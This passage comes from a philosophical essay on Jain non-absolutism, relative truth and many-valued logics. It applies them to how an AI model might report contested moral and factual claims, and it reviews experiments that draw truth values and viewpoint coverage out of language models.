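Boghossian's *Three Kinds of Relativism* distinguishes several ideas called relativism. One is that a property depends on more things than people had thought, as in famous examples from physics. Before Einstein, physicists took "these two flashes happened at the same time" to be a complete claim. In relativity, it is true or false only relative to a frame of reference (roughly, a state of motion), so two observers can give different answers and both be right. Another idea, which Boghossian calls "absolutist relativism", rests on accepting a few minimal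 absolute principles. The shoes example seems to fit this one, because everyone can accept "follow your host's customs" even though the customs vary.

Moral wrongness doesn't seem to depend on a standpoint the way simultaneity depends on a frame of reference. Physicists accepted frames of reference because relativity came with equations that convert one observer's times into the other's, so each observer could see why the other had measured something different. Nobody has an equation that converts a utilitarian's verdict into a contractarian's. The contractarian also thinks the utilitarian is mistaken about what people owe to animals, not that the two of them are judging from different standpoints.

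In *Reconstructing Hindu-Buddhist Dialogue on the Self Through the Lens of Jaina Non-Absolutism*, Irwin-Herzog (2023) gives indexing a larger role. In classical India, the Nyāya-Vaiśeṣika school held that there are many selves, each a permanent immaterial substance. Advaita Vedānta held that the real self is a single universal consciousness, and Buddhists denied that there is any permanent self. Irwin-Herzog ties such claims to different Jain standpoints and concludes that they are "not directly competitive". She has good reason not to treat the debate as one between two camps, because the camps were themselves divided. For example, one Buddhist school denied the self but affirmed a "person", and the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu argued against that position.

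Still, these philosophers worked hard to refute one another, and much of that work looks pointless if they were not competing. Irwin-Herzog partly accepts this. She denies that every statement is true and that every disagreement is superficial, and she takes the Jains to think that some disagreements are substantive, though many are not. As a rough test of which kind it has, an assistant can ask whether the parties would stop arguing after reading the indexed reply. The reply would probably end an argument about shoes, but it would not end one about meat.

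### Aspects of one reality

Matilal (1991), in *Anekānta*, states a common charge against the Jains. If a predicate applies to a thing only relative to a point of view, Jainism seems to become "a sort of facile relativism". Jain realists reject this because they hold that the aspects seen from each point of view belong to the thing itself. The essay *Anekāntavāda* argues that Jain logic resembles ethical relativism only when readers remove the metaphysics it grew out of. But some modern admirers welcome the resemblance. A contributor to *Jaina Theory of Multiple Facets of Reality and Truth* mentions the dominance of relativism in ethics while arguing for the doctrine's relevance.

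On eating meat, the realist reply would be that the act itself has several aspects. It causes suffering but breaks no agreement, so it is wrong in one respect and not in another, and both are facts about the act. Many moral philosophers with no interest in Jainism reason this way when they say that something counts against an act without settling whether to do it. But the user wanted to know whether eating farmed animals is wrong all things considered, and listing the act's aspects doesn't answer that.

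The realist reply also takes a side. On the Jain view, a strict contractarian has noticed something real about agreements but is wrong to deny that suffering also matters. This criticism may well be correct, but an assistant that builds it into the format of every reply has already decided part of the dispute.

Ranking the standpoints would at least produce a verdict, and some Jains did this. The philosopher Kundakunda placed an ultimate standpoint (*niścaya*) above an everyday one (*vyavahāra*). Although such a ranking looks one-sided, *Niścaya-Vyavahāra Nayas and Anekāntavāda* (2025) argues, partly from the works of the later author Amṛtacandra, that it is compatible with non-one-sidedness. It is harder to see how an assistant could use the idea, because it would have to say which moral theory ranks higher, and that is what the user was asking.

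### From pluralism to syncretism

Ganeri makes the more modest claim for the Jains that people of every standpoint can accept that A is assertible from the utilitarian standpoint.

This accepts the objection's conclusion that disagreement is lost but denies that the loss is a fault, because Ganeri's Jain logician never set out to say whether A is true. *Measurement as Sheafification* (2025), a paper on logic and quantum physics, describes the sevenfold scheme similarly. In its account, perspectives that can't be reduced to one another may evaluate the same proposition differently, and the task of logic is to classify these patterns of evaluation without eliminating them.

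So far this is only pluralism. Ganeri uses "syncretism" for the further Jain claim that the standpoints together give a complete account of reality, and this claim requires the axiom that he had rejected for pluralism alone:

> If p, then some standpoint asserts p.

The converse of Ganeri's axiom, "if some standpoint asserts p, then p", would make A true because utilitarianism asserts it and not-A true because contractarianism asserts that. In classical logic, every other sentence would then follow. Priest and Routley's warning about triviality applies to a syncretist who combines the standpoints in this way. Ganeri's axiom avoids the problem because it allows any number of standpoints to assert something false.

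The axiom still commits the syncretist to a great deal. For example, the number of hens alive at this moment is either even or odd, and whichever is true must be asserted from some standpoint, even though no school of philosophy has determined which it is. The Jains could attribute the assertion to their omniscient teachers, but an assistant has no such source to appeal to.

The axiom also rules out one of the seven Jain forms, a consequence Ganeri doesn't mention. He thinks the Jains held that every proposition is, in itself, either true or false. If a proposition p is true, the axiom implies that some standpoint asserts it, so p has the value t. If p is false, then not-p is true, so some standpoint asserts not-p and p has the value f. Either way, at least one standpoint is not neutral on p. But the fourth Jain form, "it is inexpressible" on its own, is for propositions on which every standpoint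 is neutral, so it can never apply, and only six forms remain.

A syncretist could reply that inexpressible matters are neither true nor false, but would then have to give up the two-valued truth that Ganeri attributes to the Jains. It seems better to drop the axiom. An assistant needs the fourth state anyway, for questions such as whether there is life on Europa, where the careful response from every standpoint may be to withhold judgment until a probe returns evidence.

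### Relative truth

Some philosophers try to keep the disagreement real by making truth itself relative. According to Dugas, their central challenge has been to explain how their theories handle disagreement better than contextualism does. A contextualist about "wrong" thinks that the word implicitly refers to a standard, which the speaker's situation supplies. A utilitarian who says "it's wrong" and a contractarian who says "it isn't" would then have nothing to argue about, like two people on the telephone, one saying "it's raining here" and the other "it isn't raining here".

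John MacFarlane, who set out his theory at book length in 2014, leaves the standard out of what the speakers say. Both of them are talking about the same claim, and its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. His best-known example is whether a food is tasty. Extended to moral standards, the theory gives these results:

| Claim | Assessed by a utilitarian | Assessed by a contractarian |
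|---|---|---|
| It is wrong by utilitarian standards | true | true |
| It isn't wrong by contractarian standards | true | true |
| It is wrong | true | false |
| It isn't wrong | false | true |

Both assessors accept the first two claims, so these involve no disagreement. Neither assessor can accept both of the last two, which MacFarlane treats as one mark of a real disagreement. On his account, a contractarian who becomes a utilitarian has to retract "it isn't wrong", but not "it isn't wrong by contractarian standards", because only the first is false by the standards she now holds.

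The table also shows why it is hard to explain faultless disagreement, in which neither party seems to have made a mistake. Pop (2013) examines such cases in *Making Sense of Faultless Disagreement*, and Dugas argues against Max Kölbel's attempt to explain them through relative truth. Each column of the table marks one party's claim as false. Only someone who looks at both columns sees that each party is right by their own standards, and that person isn't judging the claim by either standard.

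An assistant that surveys opinions is in the position of a bystander. It can report that "it is wrong" is true as assessed by a utilitarian and false as assessed by a contractarian, but this reply is again indexed to standpoints, and both parties would accept it. To say simply "it is wrong", the assistant would have to assess the claim by some standard of its own. MacFarlane's theory explains how the two parties can disagree, but it gives a bystander nothing new to say. Reconstructions of Jain debate have had a similar gap. *Context Sensitivity in Jain Philosophy*, which models the theory in a tenth-century commentary as a dialogue, leaves disputes between viewpoints to a later project.

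### Is non-one-sidedness one-sided?

The Jain doctrine is itself a claim, so a critic can ask whether it is true without qualification. If it is, there is at least one unqualified truth, which the doctrine seemed to rule out. If it is true only in a certain respect, its denial may be true in another respect, and the Jain has to grant her opponents' view the same standing as her own.

In practice the Jains gave the doctrine a special position, holding that only this theory "does justice to the complex nature of entities", as Soni puts it. Gorisse's suggestion that the doctrine operates at a higher level is one way to defend that position. Logicians make the idea of levels precise by separating a language from the language used to talk about it. "No claim in the first language is true without qualification" belongs to the second language, so it doesn't apply to itself and can't refute itself.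 The critic can then ask whether claims in the second language are true without qualification. The Jain has to either say that they are, which admits the special position, or move up to a third language, where the critic can ask the same question.

In *New Dimensions in Jaina Logic*, Mahaprajna and Tatia (1984) apply the doctrine of non-absolutism to itself in all seven forms: in some respect there is absolutism, in some respect there is non-absolutism, and so on. They explain that Jains object only to an absolutism that refutes the contrary viewpoint, so a person may make a firm claim within one standpoint. They also warn of a sham non-absolutism, which combines contrary attributes without support from a valid source of knowledge.

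This avoids a contradiction, since the absolutism they accept differs from the kind they reject. But it relies on the rule about valid sources. If that rule holds without qualification, the doctrine rests on something absolute. If it holds only in some respect, a defender of the sham version can say that he is speaking in a different respect. Jain philosophers would surely say the rule holds without qualification, given their confidence in their own account of knowledge.

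Priest applied his 2008 system to Jain relativism, and the system's facets are convenient for testing the doctrine. Let N be "no claim is true at every facet", and suppose N is true at some facets and false at others. A sentence is true in the model if it is true at one or more facets, so both N and not-N are true in the model. No explosion follows, because adjunction fails, so N is not self-refuting. But someone who asserts N has no advantage over someone who denies it.

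If N instead describes the whole model, it is often false. If each facet makes A either true or false, "A or not-A" is true at every facet. Ganeri's axioms lead to the same result. Every standpoint asserts something and whatever follows from it, so every standpoint asserts every truth of classical logic.

The strong doctrine that every claim fails from some standpoint is therefore either idle or false in these systems. A weaker doctrine is that people always justify claims from some standpoint. It can apply to itself without undermining itself, because a Jain can admit that she justifies it from her own standpoint, and others may be able to justify it from theirs.

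The weaker doctrine does start a regress. "A is assertible from the utilitarian standpoint" is also a claim, so anyone who justifies it needs a standpoint, and so does anyone who justifies the claim that she has one. But an endless series can be harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, true that this is true, and so on, yet we can know that it is raining without working through the series. The regress would be harmful only if people couldn't understand or check one claim before they had the next. But a reader can check what utilitarianism implies about meat by reading utilitarians.

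### Evidence against a standpoint

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, while the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium. Antibiotics cured many patients, and doctors came to accept the bacterial explanation. "According to the stress theory, stress causes ulcers" was true in 1982 and is still true, because evidence against a theory doesn't change what the theory says. An assistant that always answered with such reports would never have to change its answer about ulcers.

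Schang's *A One-Valued Logic for Non-One-Sidedness* defines tolerance as accepting that another view may be true "for want of any conclusive evidence against it". By that definition, doctors had good reason to tolerate both explanations for a while and then to stop. An assistant should now name the bacterium and the painkillers that cause many of the remaining cases. It needs to mention the old theory only as history.

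While an empirical question is still open, indexing each answer to the kind of evidence behind it is more useful than indexing it to the camp that holds it. From "The surveys point one way and the trials point the other", a user learns why experts disagree and what sort of study might settle the question, which she can't learn from "Some experts say yes and others say no".

### What a realist, a relativist and an expressivist would say

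Evidence can weaken a moral standpoint too, if the standpoint depends on a factual premise such as that animals feel nothing. But two people can agree on all the facts about hens and still disagree about what people owe them. What the indexed reply leaves out then depends on whether a moral disagreement is a conflict of beliefs or a clash of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* begins with this question.

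The objection to indexing applies fully if moral realism is true. A moral realist thinks there is a fact about whether eating farmed animals is wrong, whatever anyone believes. For her, "wrong according to utilitarianism" is like "according to Ptolemy, the sun goes round the earth". It is accurate and may be useful to someone comparing theories, but it doesn't answer the question. She would want the assistant to say which theory has the better arguments, or to admit it doesn't know.

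Baghramian and Carter (2025) describe relativism, roughly, as the view that standards such as right and wrong are products of differing conventions and frameworks, and have authority only within them. For such a relativist, a moral question resembles "Is it legal to drink at eighteen?", which has no answer until someone names a country. The indexed reply can be complete only if it includes the right index. A user who lives by Jain rules needs to know what those rules imply about meat, and a reply about utilitarians and contractarians may omit the only framework that has authority for her.

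An expressivist thinks that a person who calls something wrong is mainly expressing disapproval rather than describing a fact. The utilitarian wants people to stop eating farmed animals and the contractarian doesn't mind if they continue, so they disagree even if neither has a false belief. "Wrong according to utilitarianism" expresses no disapproval, since someone with no objection to eating meat could say it. The indexed reply therefore leaves out the attitude, but an assistant that dropped the index would be urging the user to share one. Some users would welcome that, but others asked for information and would resent it.

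All three philosophers can accept the indexed reply as true, but they would disagree about what an assistant might add after it. A realist would say that "So it depends on your point of view" is false. "Philosophers haven't yet discovered which view is correct" implies that one view is correct, which many relativists deny. To stay out of this second dispute, an assistant can say that philosophers also disagree about whether the question has a single correct answer.

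## Asking a language model for truth values

To use any of the logics described so far, an assistant needs a value for each claim. It could take the values from a store of claims that people have checked, but no such store covers everything users ask about. The alternative is to ask the language model itself. Several researchers have tried this since 2025, mostly with factual claims and puzzles rather than questions like whether eating meat is wrong.

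### Two questions about every claim

Allen replaces the database in Belnap's computer with a language model. For each claim, the program sends the model two separate prompts. One asks whether the model can verify the claim, and the other asks whether it can refute it. The program repeats each prompt, takes the majority answer and pairs the two results:

| | Refuted | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
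| **Verified** | both | true only |
| **Cannot verify** | false only | neither |

Each half of the pair has a third possible value, for replies that don't follow the instructions, so there are nine possible pairs. The third value never occurred in 14,400 evaluations, so in practice the method gives the four values of FDE.

The values then go to a reasoning program that uses the logic of analytic containment, a paraconsistent relative of FDE. The model assigns values only to simple claims such as "Valium is a sedative", and the logic handles compound claims. Allen proves that the rules remain sound and complete, meaning they derive every conclusion that follows in the logic and no others. The proof is short because any assignment of values the model could produce is one the logic already allowed. It requires the model's answers to stay fixed, so the program stores its first answer about each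 claim and reuses it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the answers are right, and if the model verifies a false claim, the program will still reason validly from it.

To measure how often the models' judgments are right, Allen took 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half of the pairs had correct answers. Three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller models from the same families judged the answers, first with the two prompts and then with a single true-or-false prompt. Newer models now outperform all six.

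| Test | Models | Score, two prompts | Share of items judged | Score, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.70 | 59% | 0.63 |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.61 | 50% | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | larger | 0.74 | 58% | 0.66 |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.62 | 50% | 0.57 |

The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives true and false claims equal weight. With two prompts, the score covers only the items classified as "true only" or "false only", whereas with one prompt the models had to judge every item.

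This makes the improvement smaller than it looks. Suppose the larger models had tossed a coin for the 41% of GPQA items they skipped. If the score is roughly the share of correct judgments, they would have scored 0.59 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.50, or about 0.62 overall, which is no better than the 0.63 they got with one prompt. The second prompt picked out the items the models were likely to get wrong, which is useful to an assistant that can admit it is unsure, but it didn't make them more knowledgeable. A model that gave a confidence score with its single answer could also skip its least confident 41%, but Allen's baseline didn't have that option. The two prompts took 2.6 to 3 times as long as one and used about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

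### "Both" for video games and "neither" for Columbus

The larger models assigned "both" to 30% of the GPQA items and "neither" to 11%. Every item had a known answer, so none was contested. "Both" meant only that the model had reached each answer in turn through its own reasoning.

How often this happened depended on the model. On SimpleQA, the GPT models gave "both" to 59% of items and "neither" to almost none, while the Claude models gave "both" to 20% and "neither" to 30%. Questions about video games got "both" most often (64%) and questions about history least often (36%). One would expect history to be near the top if "both" were a good sign of a contested question.

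Allen also gives two examples of claims that people could reasonably dispute, and both received the value "neither". One was that America was discovered in 1492, which depends on who counts as the discoverer. The other was that aspirin is safe for the heart. Low doses protect some patients' hearts but carry a risk of bleeding for others. On Belnap's reading, these claims should have the value "both", since there are arguments on each side.

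The word "verify" probably explains the result. A careful model that has good evidence on both sides may well reply that it can neither verify nor refute the claim. It would reply the same way about "compound7", Allen's example of a name the model has no information about. An assistant that used these prompts for the question about eating meat would therefore risk confusing dispute with ignorance, which the four values should separate. Asking whether there is a good reason to accept the claim, and whether there is a good reason to reject it, might work better, but Allen did not test such prompts.

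The method works better in a demonstration about medicines. Allen gave the program 200 facts about drugs and 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false. From the false rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the program inferred that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o refuted this and could not verify it, so the program recorded a contradiction. It found 92 contradictions, including one for each of 25 opioids that a false rule classed as non-addictive. It could still reason about everything else. The run took less than 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

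In this demonstration, "both" means that the database and the model disagree, as the ferry captain and the harbourmaster did. A pharmacist who sees it knows which two sources conflict and can look up the rule, whereas someone who sees a model contradict itself about a video game has no separate sources to consult.

### Scores that add up to more than one

*Breaking the Chains of Probability* uses degrees instead of four fixed values. Its framework is neutrosophic logic, devised by Florentin Smarandache, one of the paper's two authors. It scores a statement separately for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, each from 0 to 1. The experiment put five statements to four GPT models under three kinds of prompt, five times each, for 300 calls in all. These are the average scores under the neutrosophic prompt:

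| Statement | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Sum above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sentence is false | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 50% |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 55% |
| John, who is 1.75 metres tall, is tall | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 60% |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 70% |
| Lying to save a life is both right and wrong | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 95% |

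Ordinary probabilities for "true", "uncertain" and "false" have to sum to 1, but the scores summed to more than 1 in 66 of the 100 neutrosophic evaluations. The paper calls this "hyper-truth". It concludes that requiring a sum of 1 hides conflicts that models would otherwise report, and suggests that models already "know" that moral dilemmas are conflicted.

The prompt is a simpler explanation. It described the model as an expert in neutrosophic logic and stated that the scores did not have to sum to 1 and that a statement could be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at once. A second prompt required the scores to sum to 1, which made hyper-truth impossible by definition. Models that follow instructions would produce both results. The paper concedes much of this in its discussion, which describes the scores as declared states, not measurements of anything inside the model.

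The paper also compares the 66% with the wrong benchmark. Five-sixths of all possible triples of scores sum to more than 1, not half as the paper claims, so the benchmark for scores chosen at random should be about 83% rather than 50%. The triples that sum to 1 or less fill one corner of a cube with sides of length 1. That corner is a pyramid with a base area of 1/2 and a height of 1, so its volume is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6. Models don't choose scores at random, but a rate of 66%, which is below the benchmark, is not evidence that they tend towards conflict.

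A high sum also doesn't have to mean conflict. Someone about to toss a fair coin could call "it will land heads" half true, half false and wholly undetermined. Those scores sum to 2 without any contradiction. Truth plus falsity, without indeterminacy, would be a better measure of conflict. Its average exceeds 1 only for the statement about lying, where it is 1.08. But the wording of that statement already contains the conflict, since anyone who calls it true accepts that the lie is both right and wrong. One would have to ask about "it is right" and "it is wrong" separately to learn whether a model's judgments of the lie conflict.

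Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment with models from five other companies. This time 84% of the sums exceeded 1, almost exactly the rate for random scores. Mason also found that Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave much the same scores to the liar sentence and to statements about the number of stars and tomorrow's rain, with 0 for truth, 1 for indeterminacy and 0 for falsity. This is a problem because the three scores were meant to distinguish paradox from ignorance.

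Mason then had the models list what they could not evaluate, and why. Mistral's list included self-reference for the liar sentence, and for the statement about stars, that nobody can know the exact number. Mason compared the vocabulary of the lists for these two statements and found that they shared less than 10% of their words for every model. This is weak evidence, since lists about stars and sentences would share few words anyway.

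Two of Mason's controls are more convincing. When the statement was a tautology such as "2+2=4", average indeterminacy fell from 0.74 to 0.03, so the scores depended on the statement and not just on the format of the prompt. Mason also removed the scores and all the neutrosophic vocabulary, and asked three of the models to identify any difficulty in deciding whether the statement was true or false. All ten main themes from the earlier lists came up again in every model. A plain question was therefore enough to get the reasons, and a reason such as "nobody can count the stars" is more useful to a user than an indeterminacy of 0.87.

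### Offering "neither" as an answer

If three of five patients improved after taking a drug, neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true, because only some of them did. Linguists call this a truth-value gap, and adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They wrote 100 scenarios of this kind and asked seven models to label each sentence "True", "False" or "Neither". A second version of the prompt also explained the rule for such sentences.

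| Model | "Neither" for both sentences | "False" for both sentences | "Neither" for both, with the rule explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 54% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 58% | 4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1% | 10% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 8% | 51% | 9% |

The models got the facts right, judging "all the patients improved" and "not all the patients improved" correctly at least 96% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that the errors came from how they interpreted "the patients improved". In 92% of the cases where they called it false after reasoning step by step, they had restated it as a claim about *all* the patients. Explaining the rule helped Yi a great deal, but it made Llama label both sentences "False" in 99% of scenarios. Llama seems to have used only the part of the explanation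 about neither sentence being true.

These models are small. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. DeepSeek V3, which Mason tested, has 671 billion. The results are therefore weak evidence about the assistants that most people now use. The gap is also a special kind, because it depends on what "the patients" means when everybody knows the facts, not on a disagreement or a lack of evidence.

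In both classical logic and FDE, a sentence is false exactly when its negation is true. A model that labels both a sentence and its negation "False" breaks this rule. But a program that asked only whether each was true would get "no" twice and could record "neither". This would happen in 61% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. It seems that two yes-or-no questions can reveal gaps that a model rarely reports when offered "neither" as an option. This favours Allen's general approach, whatever the faults of the particular prompts.

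### Training a model to follow Nyāya

The experiments above changed only the prompt, but *Pramana* trained models to reason in six steps taken from the Nyāya school. The steps are to state what is in doubt, identify the sources of knowledge, give a five-part argument, test the conclusion by supposing the opposite, check for fallacies, and state whether the result is knowledge or only a hypothesis. *Pramana* chose Nyāya over Jain and Buddhist logic because Nyāya's fixed sequence of steps seemed easier to turn into a computational procedure.

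The first model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 20 worked logic puzzles. The second had 8 billion and trained on 55. Each then attempted ten new puzzles:

| Model | Followed the format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The larger model solved at least six puzzles without following the format properly, so it evidently didn't need the format to solve them. It also isn't clear that the training helped it. In a separate comparison, where a length limit cut answers short, the larger model got 40% right both before and after training, while the smaller one improved from 0% to 20%. With so few puzzles, one or two lucky answers could change any of these figures.

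When the models departed from the format, they sometimes left out the check for fallacies, the step a reader would most want to see. A model given a Jain version of the training could fail in a similar way, by learning to write "in a certain respect" before every claim even when the phrase refers to no particular respect. A challenge like those in Clerbout and Gorisse's debating game would reveal this.

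### One probability, or four

An older alternative to all these methods is for the assistant to give a probability, such as "70% likely". Probabilities are calibrated if claims rated 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Probabilities have advantages over the four values in Belnap's scheme. Anyone can check them against results, they help people decide what to do, and new evidence can move them up or down, whereas a claim that has reached the value "both" stays there.

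Researchers disagree about whether language models are good at assigning truth values. Allen describes their confidence scores as notoriously miscalibrated and cites a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* cites the same paper as showing that models can report sensible confidence when given the right prompt. The title of the 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, suggests that the second reading is more accurate.

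Even a perfectly calibrated probability has the fault that 50% can stand for either conflicting evidence or hardly any. Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, fix this by combining probability with Belnap's values. They let the probability of A and the probability of not-A vary independently, so the two no longer have to sum to 1. It helps to think of p(A) as the chance that a full search would turn up good evidence for A, and of p(not-A) as the chance that it would turn up good evidence against. A third number, p(A and not-A), is the chance that it would turn up both. Klein and colleagues then divide the possibilities into four parts:

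- belief (evidence for A only) = p(A) − p(A and not-A)
- disbelief (evidence against A only) = p(not-A) − p(A and not-A)
- conflict (evidence both ways) = p(A and not-A)
- uncertainty (no evidence) = 1 − p(A) − p(not-A) + p(A and not-A)

The four parts always sum to 1. In ordinary probability, conflict and uncertainty are both zero. Here are four situations, with invented figures, in which a cautious person who was allowed only one number might say 50%:

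| Situation | p(A) | p(not-A) | p(A and not-A) | Belief | Disbelief | Conflict | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses disagree | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Life on Europa | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A clear recording that nobody has played yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A locked drawer that holds either both witnesses' statements or nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

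The first two numbers are enough to tell the witnesses from Europa, but not the recording from the drawer. The formulas explain why. If one subtracts uncertainty from conflict, p(A and not-A) cancels out:

conflict − uncertainty = p(A) + p(not-A) − 1

So p(A) and p(not-A) give only the amount of conflict minus the amount of uncertainty. An assistant would also need the third number to report the two separately.

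Klein and colleagues also reject Dunn's earlier proposal to calculate the four numbers for "A and B" from the numbers for A and for B. That would work only if claims had no bearing on one another. The truth tables for Jain standpoints had a similar problem with "and".

A further limit, which matters more for contested questions, is that this system records conflict only within a single body of evidence. If we draw one essay at random from a pile that is half utilitarian and half contractarian, "eating farmed animals is wrong" gets 0.5 for belief, 0.5 for disbelief and 0 for conflict, because each essay is consistent. These are the same values as for the unplayed recording. If we treat the whole pile as a single body of evidence, conflict rises to 1, but we lose the record of who said what. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (Bílková, Frittella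 and colleagues, 2024) suggests a third option, giving each source its own set of probabilities. This is close to Ganeri's system with degrees added, and it seems the best of the three for an assistant.

No version of probability provides a way to check moral claims. Forecasters can test their 70% estimates against what happens, but no event will reveal whether eating farmed animals is wrong. An assistant could still give calibrated probabilities for relevant factual claims, such as that a ban on cages would raise the price of eggs.

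Allen's program could supply rough versions of these numbers, although Allen doesn't propose this use. The program repeats each prompt and keeps only the majority answer. If it kept the counts, a claim that the model verified nine times in ten and refuted eight times in ten would get 0.9 and 0.8. But the two prompts are separate, so the counts would not give the third number. They would also measure how consistent the model's answers are, not how much evidence exists, as the video-game questions show.

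Allen suggests an extension for later work that would help with this. The program could search a collection of documents twice, once for material supporting the claim and once for material against it, and show the model what it found. "Both" would then mean that there were documents on each side, and an assistant could tell the user which ones.

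## Deciding which standpoints count

In Ganeri's system, nearly any consistent body of claims can be a standpoint in the set S. Suppose S contains astronomy, geology and navigation, and the Earth is round according to all three. Adding one standpoint on which the Earth is flat makes the claim disputed, even though there is no new evidence.

A flat-earther can stay consistent by calling the photographs from orbit forgeries and positing another conspiracy whenever someone raises another objection. Physics is harder to make consistent, since Ganeri would have to treat relativity and quantum mechanics as two separate standpoints.

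If S contained every consistent body of claims, the seven states would barely distinguish one claim from another. For any claim p that logic alone doesn't settle, one consistent body of claims includes p, another includes not-p, and a third, which contains only the truths of logic, includes neither. So p would have the values t, f and u. The same goes for "the Earth is round", "eating farmed animals is wrong" and "it rained in Lisbon yesterday". The only agreed claims would be ones like "it rained in Lisbon yesterday or it didn't".

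Priest and Routley warn of a related danger in a passage that Ganeri quotes from their 1989 volume. They write that the Jain theory risks triviality unless cogent "restrictions are imposed on the parties admitted as having obtained partial truth". A paraconsistent logic can't remove this danger by itself. It blocks explosion, but if every sentence has some party that asserts it, adding up the partial truths gives every sentence without any inference. Priest and Routley also remark that such restrictions might block the contradictions themselves, which would leave little need for a paraconsistent logic.

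Reporting claims, as Ganeri does, avoids triviality, because "the Earth is flat according to flat-earthers" is true and harmless. But this doesn't help a user who reads that the shape of the Earth is disputed. The Jain rule that a standpoint goes wrong when it denies the others doesn't help either, because astronomers deny that the Earth is flat as firmly as flat-earthers deny that it is round. A Jain might answer that the ground is flat with respect to a building site and curved with respect to the whole planet. That is true, but flat-earthers would not accept it as a statement of their view.

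### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Researchers in pluralistic alignment have tried to define which answers an assistant should include. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.

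They then distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and each does something different with S:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | In terms of standpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers, or a synthesis of them | Lists the answers across S |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has chosen | Fixes one member of S |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in some population do | Puts weights on S |

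The *Roadmap* does not make this translation into standpoints, and the translation is inexact in places. An answer in an Overton window can be a bare opinion, whereas a standpoint includes the claims that support it.

The definition of a reasonable answer is too broad for some empirical questions. A sizeable minority of Americans doubt that humans are the main cause of climate change. Their answer is therefore reasonable by the second half of the definition, even though the evidence has settled the question against them. The definitions allow an answer to be correct while its denial is reasonable.

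Weights would at least show how lopsided a disagreement is, which Ganeri's states don't:

| People who assert p | People who deny p | Values of p | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3 | t, f | 0.97 and 0.03 |
| 50 | 50 | t, f | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Counting standpoints wouldn't fix this. If the 97 people share one theory and the 3 share another, S has two members and the count is one against one. The weights have to come from outside the logic, either from a count of people or from a judgment of the evidence.

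Distributional pluralism is a strange way to answer questions, though. If 3% of a population thought the Earth was flat, a model that matched the population would give that answer to 3 in every 100 users. Sorensen and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as trying out a survey on a simulated public. They leave open which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should match. Reporting the weights in words would be more helpful to most users.

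Weights can also hide mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50% right. In another of their examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only 10% of the total, but it leaves out the third answer entirely.

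Steering can change a model's answer without bringing it closer to the perspective it is supposed to represent. A model told to answer as a member of some group may exaggerate a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, both with and without the instruction. If the distance is 0.3 without the instruction and 0.4 with it, the instruction has made the model worse at representing the group. There is no survey to compare with for contractarianism, so someone would have to check the model's answer against what contractarians have written.

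A model may also narrow the range of views it presents without the user asking it to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model covers. Models covered fewer once a user had revealed what he believed. A user who mentions that he is a vegetarian may therefore see fewer of the arguments for eating meat, though he would need them to test his view.

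### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for scoring a survey of views. One set contains the views that people support or consider defensible, and the other contains the views in the model's reply:

- coverage = (supported views in the reply) ÷ (all supported views)
- validity = (supported views in the reply) ÷ (all views in the reply)

Suppose a city's residents support four positions on car-free streets: add many more, add more with exemptions for disabled drivers, keep the current ones, or reopen them to cars.

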